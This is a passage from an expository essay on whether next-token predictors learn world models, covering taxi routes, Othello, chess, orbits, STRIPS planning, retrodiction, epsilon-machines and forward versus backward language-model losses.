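| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
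| Shortest in traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model's compression score is less bad than it looks. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations for each pair of prefixes, and a single failure gave the pair a score of zero. If all pairs were equally difficult and the continuations independent, a score of 0.50 would mean that about 98% of continuations passed. When they lowered the threshold from 1% to 0.01%, the model's compression score rose to 0.79, and its distinction scores were still 1.00 and 0.97.

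They also drew the map implied by 6,400 of this model's routes. Their algorithm used real streets wherever possible and added an imaginary one only when a route required it. The resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions or crossed over other streets. For comparison, they drew a second map from valid routes, with random errors added at the same rate as the model's. That map was much closer to the real one, which suggests that the model's errors were not just occasional random mistakes.

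Detours reduced the share of valid routes much more for the shortest-route model than for the random-walk model. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by a random legal turn, the shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. With a 10% chance, it fell to 8%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of its turns were random, and 74% of the time when three quarters were. When three quarters of its turns were instead replaced by the legal turn it considered least likely, 51% of its routes were valid.

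Shortest routes alone don't contain enough information about the rest of the map, so the results for models trained on them don't show that those models were bad at predicting their data. An ideal predictor of shortest routes gives zero probability to a legal turn that wastes time, just as it does to a turn into a wall. Its training routes also contain no detours, so they give it no information about what to do after one. The prefixes in the compression test were random walks, which such a model would rarely have seen.

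Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello. Li and colleagues' model, trained on random games, scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall. A model trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. Experts avoid many legal moves because they are bad, so a model trained only on experts' games can't easily distinguish bad moves from illegal ones.

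But random data doesn't always work better. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained chess models with 86 million parameters and searched for legal sequences of moves after which a model would make an illegal one. Against an opponent who moved at random, a next-token model trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 67% of games, while one trained on 16 million human games did so in only 11%.

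A more effective opponent chose the legal move that made an illegal reply most likely. It got an illegal reply in 97% of games against the model trained on 10 million random games. None of the 24 models always followed the rules. Unlike in Othello, the board that a probe could read from the activations had no causal effect on the predictions in most of the models.

### A good map, badly used

Vafa and colleagues inferred the taxi model's map from its routes. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the model trained on random walks and found a much better map. They identified the taxi's current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also changed the activations to move the taxi's represented position next to its destination. The model then took the correct final turn in at least one trial for 99.3%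 of the intersections they could test.

To test whether the model knew how intersections were connected, they inserted the representation of one intersection, gave the model a legal turn, and checked which other intersection's representation increased the most. The correct intersection came first for 77% of streets and was among the top five for 93%. Beckmann and colleagues call the map highly faithful, which seems right for the intersections but a little generous for the streets.

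They attribute most of the model's illegal turns to errors in its representation of the taxi's location. The model's activations have 1,600 dimensions, too few to give each of the thousands of intersections a separate direction, so the intersections' representations overlap. The current intersection's representation is normally the strongest, but it weakens when the taxi has made at least 60 turns and is still at least 20 turns from its destination. Another intersection's representation can then become stronger, and the model makes a turn that would be legal there. These conditions hold in only 0.1% of states in ordinary routes, but in 5.4% of states in the tests used to draw the map.

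Experiments on the activations support this explanation. In one common type of error, removing the interference from other intersections cut the probability the model gave to illegal turns by 80%.

Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 pairs of prefixes from the compression test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed, they could read the correct shared intersection from the model's activations after each prefix. When they moved the destination farther away without changing the prefixes, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. A low score can therefore mean that the model stops tracking its position correctly later in a long route, even if it correctly represented the two prefixes as leading to the same place.

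This changes the diagnosis more than the practical conclusion. The model has learned most of the map and uses it to choose turns, but its directions would still sometimes include a turn where there is no street. On the third of the graded tests, which measures whether knowledge holds up when conditions change, the model does well with a few detours but badly with many.

Adding layers to the model may help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that this substantially improved results on the taxi data, while making the layers wider hardly helped. Its tests avoided trips that required planning further ahead than the training routes did, so that planning failures would not be mistaken for errors in the model's map.

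### From orbits to forces

Astronomers could predict the planets' positions from Kepler's ellipses before Newton found a law of force that also explains falling objects and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model trained to predict orbits would also learn that law.

They tested this with an inductive-bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the data allow many. If a model has learned Newtonian mechanics, it should generalise from a few examples of a new task in ways that depend on the planets' masses, positions and velocities. For a world with a finite number of states, the probe works like this:

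1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and create a small set of sequences with the labels of the states they lead to.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the trained model to predict these labels, and record its predictions for new sequences.
3. Repeat this with many different random labellings.
4. Calculate how often two sequences get the same prediction.

There are two scores:

respecting state = P(same prediction | same state)

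distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. For orbits, whose states vary continuously, they instead compare the model's generalisations with those of a predictor given the true state.

The transformer had 109 million parameters and learned from 10 million simulated sequences, each describing a different solar system. It predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. But on new tasks, it often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

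Newton's law makes the force between a planet and its sun proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model to predict this force, then used symbolic regression to search for a short formula that fit its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the predictions came from a simple method with access to the true states, symbolic regression recovered the correct law all five times.

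They conclude that the model applies a different law to each sample. The formulas are rather weak evidence for this, because symbolic regression returns a formula even for predictions that follow no law. The poor predictions are better evidence that the model hadn't learned Newtonian mechanics in a form it could apply.

A planet's mass could also explain some of the failure, but not all of it. Mass has almost no effect on a planet's orbit around a much heavier sun, so no predictor could learn it from the positions. The predictions were still poor when Vafa and colleagues removed the effect of mass by scaling the forces in each orbit so that the largest was 1. Training on pairs of bodies with similar masses didn't solve the problem either.

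*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the failure to how positions were encoded as tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, the representations of neighbouring intervals were as unrelated as those of distant ones. Even after training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates only roughly (R² = 0.86). A model that doesn't represent positions accurately will have trouble calculating distances, and therefore forces.

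Liu and colleagues trained smaller transformers to predict the coordinates directly as numbers, adding noise to the inputs so that errors would accumulate more slowly. They then varied how many past positions the transformers received as input. With 100 positions, a probe recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With two positions, R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

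We can see why from an approximate form of Newton's equation of motion. If a is the acceleration, which is proportional to the force, and Δt is the time between observations, then

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a(Δt)²

A transformer given only two positions needs something like the force to predict the next one. Given a hundred, it can fit an ellipse and continue along it. The transformers with the longer context represented force less precisely, but they predicted more accurately because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

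The ellipse describes the orbits correctly, but it can't be used to predict what would happen if a second star arrived. Liu and colleagues' result is easier to achieve than the one Vafa and colleagues were looking for. Liu and colleagues kept the sun's mass the same in all their simulations, so the force depended only on the planet's position, and they used probes instead of testing whether the transformer could apply the force to new tasks.

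### States with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also used their inductive-bias probe on Othello. The trained transformer chose a legal top move 99.9% of the time, but it scored only 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. An untrained transformer that received only the fine-tuning scored 0.71 and 0.84.

One reason is that different boards can have the same legal moves. The trained transformer scored 0.46 for distinguishing such boards and 0.63 for distinguishing boards with different legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned another type of network to reconstruct the board, the network often produced a board with some discs wrong but exactly the right legal moves.

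A perfect predictor of whole games would have to distinguish these boards, because they eventually lead to different moves. But confusing any one pair adds little to the loss, so training does little to correct it.

Next-token training still helped the transformer answer new questions about the board. After fine-tuning, it correctly identified the player with more discs 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a transformer with no earlier training, so it partly passes the second graded test. The inductive-bias probe is a harder version of that test because its labels are arbitrary and each fine-tuned copy sees only 100 examples.

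### Learning rules that a planner can use

If a model has learned the rules of its world, it should be possible to extract them and use them for planning. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, tried this with STRIPS, a standard language for describing planning problems. A STRIPS state is a list of facts that are true. Each action has preconditions, which must be true beforehand, and effects, which add or delete facts:

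new state = (old state + added facts) − deleted facts

For example, a robot can stack block A on block B only if it is holding A and nothing is on top of B. Afterwards, A is on B, the robot's hand is empty, and the top of B is no longer clear.

Transformers were trained on 100,000 action sequences for each of five kinds of problem, including stacking blocks, solving sliding puzzles and delivering packages. Their task was to predict whether each action was possible given the actions before it. Extra actions at the beginning and end of a sequence gave information about the first and last states, but the input never included the states in between.

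They then recovered the rules by querying a trained transformer for which facts were true before and after each action in its training sequences. They counted a fact as a precondition if it was true at least 95% of the time before the action, and they counted the most common change as the effect. A standard planning program used these rules to solve new problems.

In the version with eight blocks, a standard transformer classified 99.4% of its training sequences correctly, but only 24% of test sequences that were up to four times as long. Rules extracted from its answers on the short sequences produced a correct plan for every new problem, but rules extracted from its answers on the long sequences never did. Like the taxi model, the transformer had learned the right rules but couldn't apply them reliably over longer sequences. A version whose attention favoured the most recent relevant action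 classified 99.8% of the long sequences correctly.

This is the clearest positive result, because a separate planner could use what the transformer had learned to solve new problems. But the training data was much more informative than ordinary text because it labelled impossible actions as impossible. Ordinary text mostly shows what people wrote, so a reader has to guess what they couldn't have written. The researchers also supplied the names of the facts that the planner needed.

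### Do small models tell us anything about large ones?

Most of these models are tiny by current standards, and each learned about only one small world. A large language model has been trained on physics textbooks, so it doesn't have to rediscover Newton's law from the positions of planets. The orbit experiments are therefore poor evidence that large models lack knowledge of physics, but better evidence about whether predicting raw observations is enough to discover a law nobody has written down.

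The small models had the advantage of abundant data on a narrow subject. The random-walk taxi model was trained on 4.7 billion tokens about 4,580 intersections, or about a million tokens per intersection. Large models are trained on far less text about most of the places and systems they have to describe. Some of the small models' problems, such as weak performance in rare situations, don't come from a shortage of data and could well occur in larger models too.

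The positive results extend to somewhat larger models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples, and the features were similar across models.

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues tested large language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues would be consistent with each set. On the compression score, which measures this kind of consistency, GPT-4 got 0.21. The highest score, from a version of Qwen 1.5, was 0.53.

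This score is also strict, because up to five answers had to agree for each pair. If each answer were equally likely to agree, independently of the others, a score of 0.21 would mean that each agreed about 73% of the time. These models are old and had further training after next-token prediction, so the result is only weak evidence about current models or about next-token prediction alone.

The 2025 study of orbits included a small test of three newer models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law surely appeared many times in all three models' training data, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied to a list of unlabelled numbers.

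## Does knowing the past take different knowledge from knowing the future?

The models trained on games, routes and orbits all predicted forward. A model could also work backward from the end of a sequence, predicting each symbol from the ones that follow it. If a forward model and a backward model both have exact probabilities and unlimited computing power, they predict equally well on average, but one may need more memory than the other.

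### Equal uncertainty in both directions

Take a stationary process, meaning one whose probabilities stay the same over time, and let H(L) be the entropy of a block of L symbols in a row. The uncertainty about the last symbol, given the rest of the block, is the entropy of the whole block minus that of the first L − 1 symbols. The uncertainty about the first symbol, given the rest, is the entropy of the whole block minus that of the last L − 1 symbols. In a stationary process, those two shorter blocks have the same entropy, so

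H(last symbol | the rest) = H(L) − H(L − 1) = H(first symbol | the rest)

As the block gets longer, the left side approaches the entropy rate for forward prediction, and the right side approaches the entropy rate for retrodiction. Ellison, Mahoney and Crutchfield (2009) use this argument in *Prediction, Retrodiction, and The Amount of Information Stored in the Present* to prove that a stationary process is equally predictable in both directions. In such a process, both the total loss and the average loss per symbol are the same in either direction. For the sentences of the form A × B = CD, only the total loss was the same, because each position had its own statistics.

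### Why the memory can differ

Reverse causal states are the mirror image of causal states. They group together futures that give the same probabilities for the past:

P(past | future 1) = P(past | future 2) for every past

The reverse epsilon-machine consists of these states and the probabilities of moving between them as a reader works backward. It is the smallest ideal retrodictor, just as the forward epsilon-machine is the smallest ideal predictor.

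*Causal Asymmetry in a Quantum World* (Thompson, Garner and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple case in which the two kinds of knowledge differ, called the heralding coin. In its simplest version, someone tosses a fair coin repeatedly, writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and then replaces the first 0 in every run of 0s with a 2.

A forward reader only has to remember whether the last symbol was a 1. After a 1, the next symbol is equally likely to be 1 or 2. After any other symbol, it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each case occurs half the time, so the reader stores one bit.

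A backward reader has to remember which of the three symbols it has just read. A 2 always follows a 1, a 0 follows either a 0 or a 2, and a 1 can follow any of the three. Half of the symbols are 1s, a quarter are 0s and a quarter are 2s, so the reader stores 1.5 bits. If it remembered only whether the last symbol it read was a 1, its average loss would rise from 1 bit per symbol to 1.5.

Thompson and colleagues give the example of a glass that falls and shatters. To predict where the pieces will go, we need the position, speed and orientation of one glass. To work out how the glass fell, we may need information about every piece. But retrodiction isn't always harder. They describe a family of processes in which an ideal retrodictor needs at most log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits of memory, while the memory an ideal predictor needs can be arbitrarily large.

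The difference also depends on storing the states in ordinary memory. Thompson and colleagues prove that the best quantum models of the heralding coin need the same amount of memory in both directions, 0.81 bits for a fair coin. Current language models run on ordinary computers, so they can't avoid the difference this way.

### The random insertion process

*Time's Barbed Arrow* (Crutchfield, Ellison and Mahoney, 2009) works through a richer example, the random insertion process. The process repeatedly writes a random bit. If the bit is 1, it then writes another 1, and if the bit is 0, it writes a second random bit followed by a 1. The sequence is therefore a string of blocks with no spaces between them. If each random bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, half of the blocks are 11, a quarter are 001 and a quarter are 011.

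A forward reader needs three states.

| Forward state | Position in the block | Next symbol | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | At the start | 0 or 1, equally likely | 2/5 |
| B | After an opening 0 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 1/5 |
| C | Before the final symbol | 1, certain | 2/5 |

The shares follow from the average length of a block, which is 2.5 symbols. Every block passes through A and C once, and half of the blocks pass through B. The stored information is the entropy of the state:

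−2 × (2/5) log₂ (2/5) − (1/5) log₂ (1/5) ≈ 1.522 bits

A backward reader needs four states.

| Reverse state | What the reader has just read | Preceding symbol | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | The final 1 of a block | 1 (probability 3/4) or 0 (1/4) | 2/5 |
| E | 11 at the end of a block | 1 (probability 2/3) or 0 (1/3) | 3/10 |
| F | 01 at the end of a block | 0, certain | 1/10 |
| G | All of a three-symbol block | 1, certain | 1/5 |

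In state E, the reader has seen 11, which could be a complete block or the end of 011. Complete 11 blocks are twice as common as 011 blocks, so with probability 2/3 the block is complete and the preceding symbol is the final 1 of another block. The entropy of the four shares is about 1.846 bits.

The average uncertainty per symbol is still the same for both readers. The forward reader has one bit of uncertainty in each of A and B and none in C, so the average is 2/5 + 1/5 = 0.6 bits. The backward reader has 0.811 bits in D and 0.918 in E, so the average is 2/5 × 0.811 + 3/10 × 0.918, which is also 0.6 bits.

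The forward reader needs less memory because it can forget sooner. Just before the final 1, the kind of block no longer matters. The backward reader sees that 1 first, when the block's length is still unknown, and has to keep track of several possibilities until it can determine the length.

### What past and future share

At any point between two symbols, the text before it determines the forward state, and the text after it determines the reverse state. The bidirectional machine tracks both. Its states are the pairs that can occur, which have the following probabilities.

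| | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/5 | 0 | 1/5 |
| B | 0 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 0 |
| C | 2/5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For example, the forward state is A at 2/5 of all points. At half of those points, the next block is 11, which puts the backward reader in E. At the rest, it is a three-symbol block, which puts the backward reader in G. The entropy of the five pairs of states is 2.122 bits. Storing the two states separately would take 1.522 + 1.846 = 3.368 bits, so storing them together takes 1.246 fewer bits.

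That saving is also the excess entropy, which is the mutual information between the whole past and the whole future. Crutchfield and colleagues prove that it always equals the mutual information between the forward and reverse states. The forward state contains everything in the past that helps predict the future, and the reverse state contains everything in the future that helps infer the past, so replacing each infinite sequence with its state preserves the mutual information. Before this result, there was no general way to calculate the excess entropy exactly from an epsilon-machine.

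The remaining 2.122 − 1.246 = 0.876 bits are the crypticity, the part of the stored information that the past and future don't share. It has two parts:

- Someone who knows the whole future can't always tell what the forward state was. The only doubtful case is E, which occurs at 3/10 of all points and leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty between A and B. The average is 0.275 bits.
- Someone who knows the whole past can't always tell what the reverse state will be. A and B, which together make up 3/5 of all points, each leave one bit of uncertainty. The average is 0.6 bits.

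Crutchfield and colleagues compare this to encryption, because a process can have a lot of internal structure that the mutual information between its past and future doesn't reveal. The comparison seems a little strong, because someone who has read the text on both sides of a point can work out both states, and the 0.6 bits are just uncertainty about which symbols come next. The 0.275 bits are more surprising, because an ideal predictor has to store them even though they can't be inferred from the future symbols. *How Hidden are Hidden Processes?* (Mahoney, Ellison and colleagues, 2011) uses "crypticity" for this part alone.

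A process can have identical forward and reverse machines and still have crypticity. For example, the bidirectional machine of the golden mean process, which never produces two 0s in a row, stores 1.333 bits more than the past and future share. The even process also has identical forward and reverse machines, but it has no crypticity. Its 1s come in blocks of even length, so the number of 1s just before a point is odd exactly when the number just after it is odd, and the forward and reverse states determine each other.

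The purpose of the bidirectional machine is less clear, and Ellison and colleagues say that its practical meaning needs more study. *Information Symmetries in Irreversible Processes* (2011) warns that the machine can predict or retrodict, but gives the wrong joint probabilities when used to do both at once. The 2.122 bits are best understood as the memory of a reader who can switch direction at any point without losing information, rather than as the memory a predictor needs.

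### A closer look at a single symbol

Jurgens and Crutchfield (2025), in *Taxonomy of Prediction*, divide these quantities further by considering one symbol together with the forward and reverse states just before and after it. The information in five variables generally divides into more than thirty parts, but here the rules for updating the states force all but fourteen of them to be zero.

Some of the fourteen measures divide new information into the part that helps predict what follows and the part that doesn't. In the random insertion process, each symbol provides an average of 0.6 bits that the past didn't contain. Of these, 0.4 bits help predict what follows. They come from the first symbol of each block, which determines the block's length. The other 0.2 bits come from the inserted symbol, which is unrelated to anything before or after it.

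The even and golden mean processes have the same entropy rate, 0.667 bits of new information per symbol. In the even process, all of that information helps predict the future, while in the golden mean process only 0.21 bits of it does. The entropy rate therefore doesn't measure how much of the new information is useful for prediction.

Jurgens and Crutchfield also separate stored information that a reader can discard after one step from information it must keep longer. In the random insertion process, the 0.275 bits that never show up in future symbols can all be discarded after one step. The forward reader has to distinguish A from B, but if the next symbol is a 1, both lead to C and the difference no longer matters.

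Ellison and colleagues provide algorithms for calculating all fourteen measures exactly, but these work only if both machines are finite, and a process with a finite forward machine can have an infinite reverse one. The algorithms probably can't be applied to language. Ellison and colleagues cite estimates that the excess entropy of natural language grows roughly as the square root of the length of the text. An ideal predictor stores at least as much information as the excess entropy, so if these estimates are right, no finite machine could predict or retrodict language perfectly.

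### Knowledge as predictions about the future

A reverse causal state gives probabilities for the whole past, but often we only want to know one thing about it, such as how much fuel a car has used. Reinforcement learning researchers have studied this kind of question, partly because Ring and others have proposed that knowledge consists of predictions.

The usual tool for expressing such predictions is the general value function. An agent moves between states by following a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. At every step it receives a signal, R, which can be anything we want to predict, such as the fuel used. A discount, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the state and determines how much later signals count. The discounted sum of future signals from time t is

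Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γ(Sₜ₊₁) × Gₜ₊₁

and the general value function gives the average of Gₜ for each state Sₜ. Setting γ to 0 in a state makes the sum stop there. For example, if γ is 0 at the destination and 1 everywhere else, the function predicts how much fuel a trip will use.

An agent can learn many general value functions at once from the same experience. Some of them can describe policies other than the one the agent is following, and learning these is called off-policy learning.

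In *Learning Retrospective Knowledge with Reverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Zhang, Veeriah and Whiteson argue that general value functions can't easily answer a different question: if a car is now at B, how much fuel should it have? The answer depends on when the car last had a full tank and how it got to B. A general value function can ignore everything after a certain event, but this question requires ignoring everything before the last full tank.

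Their main example is a small drone that moves between four places arranged in a circle, with a charger at place 4. A clockwise move uses 2% of the battery and a counterclockwise move uses 1%. Suppose we find the drone at place 1 and want to know how much energy it has used since it was last at the charger.

An ordinary value function that starts at the charger and stops at place 1 can't answer this, because the total should reset whenever the drone returns to the charger. If the drone goes from the charger to place 3, back to the charger and then to place 1, the signal would have to cancel whatever the drone had used before it returned. A signal that depends only on the current place and move can't do that.

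Including the battery level in the state would solve that problem, but it would also create many more states and make it much harder to learn about several kinds of signal at once. Zhang and colleagues concede that an ordinary value function might work in some cases with enough adjustments. Their argument shows only that the forward form is poorly suited to such questions.

A simpler reply is that if the drone has a battery gauge, "how much charge should it have at place 1?" can be treated as a prediction of what the gauge will show there. The drone could learn this by averaging past readings. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary regression of this kind is a special case of their method. But the average holds only for the policy that produced the readings, so we couldn't use it to predict the charge of a drone that flew differently.

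### The reverse recursion

Their solution is to run the sum backward:

Bₜ = Rₜ + γ(Sₜ₋₁) × Bₜ₋₁

Here Bₜ is the discounted sum of past signals. If the signal is the drone's energy use, and γ is 0 at the charger and 1 elsewhere, then Bₜ is the energy the drone has used since it was last at the charger. A reverse general value function gives the average of Bₜ for each current state.

Suppose the drone moves clockwise with probability 0.1 and counterclockwise with probability 0.9. It spends equal time at all four places, so a drone at place 1 came clockwise from the charger with probability 0.1 and counterclockwise from place 2 with probability 0.9. If u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the expected amounts used at places 1, 2 and 3, then

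u₁ = 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (1 + u₂)

u₂ = 0.1 × (2 + u₁) + 0.9 × (1 + u₃)

u₃ = 0.1 × (2 + u₂) + 0.9 × 1

The solution is about 3.5% for place 1, 2.7% for place 2 and 1.4% for place 3, so a drone at place 1 should have about 96.5% of its charge left. An ordinary value function for place 1 gives 1.4%, which is how much charge the drone will use before it next reaches the charger. The two numbers differ because most drones at place 1 have come the long way round and are about to reach the charger.

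The drone can learn the answers without knowing these probabilities. After each move, it can adjust its estimate for the new place toward the energy it just used plus its estimate for the previous place. If the previous place was the charger, it leaves out that place's estimate. Zhang and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the right values when each state has its own entry in a table, and to a fixed approximation when each estimate is a weighted sum of features.

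The proof assumes a finite number of states and an ergodic process, one that can get from any state to any other and settles into fixed long-run frequencies. The discount must also cut off the sum eventually. The drone meets these conditions because each move has a 1% chance of failing and leaving it in place, which keeps it from alternating strictly between odd and even places. The answer applies only after the drone has been running for a while. For example, if it left the charger one step ago and is now at place 1, it has used exactly 2%.

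Off-policy learning also requires knowing how much more or less often each state occurs under the policy of interest than under the one that produced the data. If the agent has to estimate these ratios, the proof no longer guarantees convergence.

### Experiments with retrospective knowledge

Zhang and colleagues first tested whether a drone could use retrospective knowledge to detect its own faults. The drone learned from random movements what battery use to expect if it moved clockwise 10% of the time. It then flew that way for 10,000 steps before the researchers introduced a fault. In one version it began to move clockwise 90% of the time, and in another it used an extra 2% of its battery on half of its steps. The drone's estimate of how likely a fault was rose in both cases. It needed to store only a running total rather than a log of the whole flight.

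But all three NeurIPS reviewers of *Learning Retrospective Knowledge with Reverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) pointed out that the estimates were already high before anything had gone wrong. They were above 0.5 for the drone and above 0.8 in a similar test with a simulated robotic arm. The estimate is the chance that a normal reading would differ from the observed one by more than a set amount, so when normal readings vary a lot, nearly every reading gets a high score. Zhang and colleagues say that simple rules of thumb would detect these faults better, and present the experiment only as a demonstration.

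They also tested whether learning about the past helps an agent with its main task. They trained agents on ten Atari games and gave some of them the additional task of answering questions about the past. A second network learned to generate these questions. The agents with this task did better than agents with no additional task in seven of the ten games, and by more than 25% in five. But agents that answered questions about the future instead did better still in most of the games, and worse in only three.

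This suggests that learning about the past can improve an agent's internal representations, though usually less than learning about the future. The evidence is thin because each result is an average of only three training runs. Zhang and colleagues also chose the ten games in which a different additional task had helped most, rather than a random sample.

*A Unified Off-Policy Evaluation Approach for General Value Function* (2021) later extended the method to sets of backward functions in which the signal for one function can depend on the values of others.

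### Can Bayes' rule recover the past?

A defender of forward prediction could reply that none of this requires new knowledge. A perfect predictor of complete sequences specifies their joint distribution, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability of any past given any future.

This reply is right about the rules of the process for an observer with unlimited computing power. Suppose a backward reader of the random insertion process has just read 11 at the end of a block. The forward machine is in A twice as often as in B, and each state produces 11 with probability 1/2. Bayes' rule therefore gives A a probability of 2/3, as the reverse machine does.

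Ellison and colleagues use this method to construct the whole reverse machine. They first reverse every transition:

P(symbol, earlier state | later state) = P(symbol, later state | earlier state) × P(earlier state) / P(later state)

They then work backward through the sequence, keeping a probability for each forward state. In their examples, each recurring set of probabilities is a reverse causal state. State E, for instance, is a probability of 2/3 for forward state A and 1/3 for B.

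The formula requires the long-run frequency of each state as well as the forward transition probabilities. Suppose two towns lie on either side of B, and a tenth of the drivers in each town go to B every day. A car at B is more likely to have come from the larger town, but we can't tell which town that is if we know only that a tenth of each town's drivers go to B. A perfect predictor of complete sequences also has the frequencies, because they are part of the joint distribution, but a system that has learned only to continue a given beginning may not have them.

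General value functions usually contain even less information. If an agent has learned only that a drone at place 1 will use 1.4% of its battery before the next charge, it can't calculate from this that the drone has already used 3.5%. To apply Bayes' rule, it would need the probability of every move and the frequency of every place. Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent has neither, so they learn the reverse values directly. Whether an agent can work out the past from its predictions therefore depends on whether they determine the joint distribution, and a few well-chosen value functions usually don't.

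Bayes' rule also can't restore details that a predictor has discarded. A forward reader in state C can predict with certainty that a 1 comes next, but it may not have stored the symbol it has just read. The state alone gives only a 3/4 probability that the symbol was a 1. To identify that symbol later, the reader needs a record of it, however well it has learned the rules.

The rule also doesn't reduce the memory that retrodiction takes. A backward reader who calculates everything from the forward machine still has to distinguish D, E, F and G, because they imply different pasts. If a process has an infinite reverse machine, such a reader would have to keep track of infinitely many beliefs, even if a forward reader needed only a few states. This all assumes that the reader can do the calculation, which for some sequences would take far longer than predicting forward.

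## Why does the order of the data matter to a learner with limited computing power?

Real models are limited in size and amount of training, so one direction can be harder for them to learn than the other, even though the text has the same entropy in both.

### Forward and backward losses on ordinary text

Papadopoulos and colleagues gave their forward and backward models the same design and training. Their main experiments used a transformer with 405 million parameters, similar in design to OpenAI's GPT-2, that could process 256 tokens at a time. Each model trained on about 27 billion tokens of web text, enough for one pass through the French text.

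In English, the forward model's final loss was 2.88 nats per token and the backward model's was 2.902. In French, the losses were 2.788 and 2.862. These small differences mean that the forward model typically gave the correct token a probability about 2% higher in English and 8% higher in French. A larger backward model usually had a lower loss than a smaller forward one, so size mattered much more than direction.

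The gap grew with the size of the model. The table shows how much higher the backward loss was than the forward loss.

| Parameters | French | English |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 million | 0.15% | −0.33% |
| 22 million | 1.49% | 0.11% |
| 55.6 million | 1.64% | 0.26% |
| 162 million | 2.07% | 0.49% |
| 405 million | 2.65% | 0.76% |

The gap also grew as the context increased from 16 to 512 tokens. A model that sees only two tokens at a time just has to learn how often each pair occurs, which is equally easy in both directions. So the gap probably comes from connections between distant parts of a text. It would disappear if both models reached the entropy of the text, but over this range it widened as the models improved.

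The result doesn't seem to be an accident of the method. Byte-pair encoding builds its vocabulary from text in the normal order, which might favour forward models. So the researchers reversed the French and Greek text letter by letter, built new vocabularies from it, and found the same gap. They also found a forward advantage in German, Turkish, Finnish, Vietnamese, Greek and Indonesian, and later in Tagalog, Hebrew and Arabic. Recurrent networks had smaller gaps, and the two smallest recurrent networks trained on English did slightly better backward.

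### Multiplying and factoring

Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because some calculations are easier to do than to undo. A model could memorise the 81 products of single digits, so they built a much larger set of products from the 9,592 prime numbers below 100,000. Each sentence gave two primes, smaller one first, and then their product with its digits reversed. They trained a transformer on 100 million of these sentences in each direction.

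The table compares its losses, in nats, with those of an ideal predictor.

| | Ideal forward | Model forward | Ideal backward | Model backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller prime | 8.98 | 8.98 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Larger prime | 8.67 | 8.67 | 0 | 8.41 |
| Product | 0 | 4.55 | 17.64 | 21.56 |
| Total | 17.6 | 22.2 | 17.6 | 30.0 |

The forward model predicted the primes as well as possible and had partly learned to multiply them. The backward model was given the product first, which fully determines both primes. But its loss on the larger prime was 8.41 nats, compared with 8.98 for a predictor that ignores the product, an improvement of only 0.57 nats, or less than one bit. Given the larger prime as well, it predicted the smaller one almost perfectly. It also lost 3.9 nats on the product, because it was bad at recognising which numbers are products of two primes in this range.

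A computer can easily factor numbers this small by trying all 9,592 primes. The experiment therefore shows what this transformer failed to learn, not what is infeasible.

### Simple rules with complicated inverses

People rarely write about the factors of large numbers, so this can't be the main reason for the gap in English or French. Papadopoulos and colleagues also describe a milder asymmetry in artificial "linear languages". A sentence in one of these languages is a random string of bits, x, followed by a second string, y. Each bit of y is the sum of certain bits of x, where 1 + 1 counts as 0. The rule is sparse if each sum has only a few terms.

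Here is a small example:

y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₁ + x₂, y₃ = x₂ + x₃, y₄ = x₃ + x₄

A forward reader never needs more than two bits of x to predict a bit of y. A backward reader knows y and has to predict x₄ first. Solving the equations gives

x₄ = y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄

so the backward reader needs all four bits. If the strings had 25 bits, it would need all 25. In general, the inverse of a sparse rule tends to be less sparse than the rule itself.

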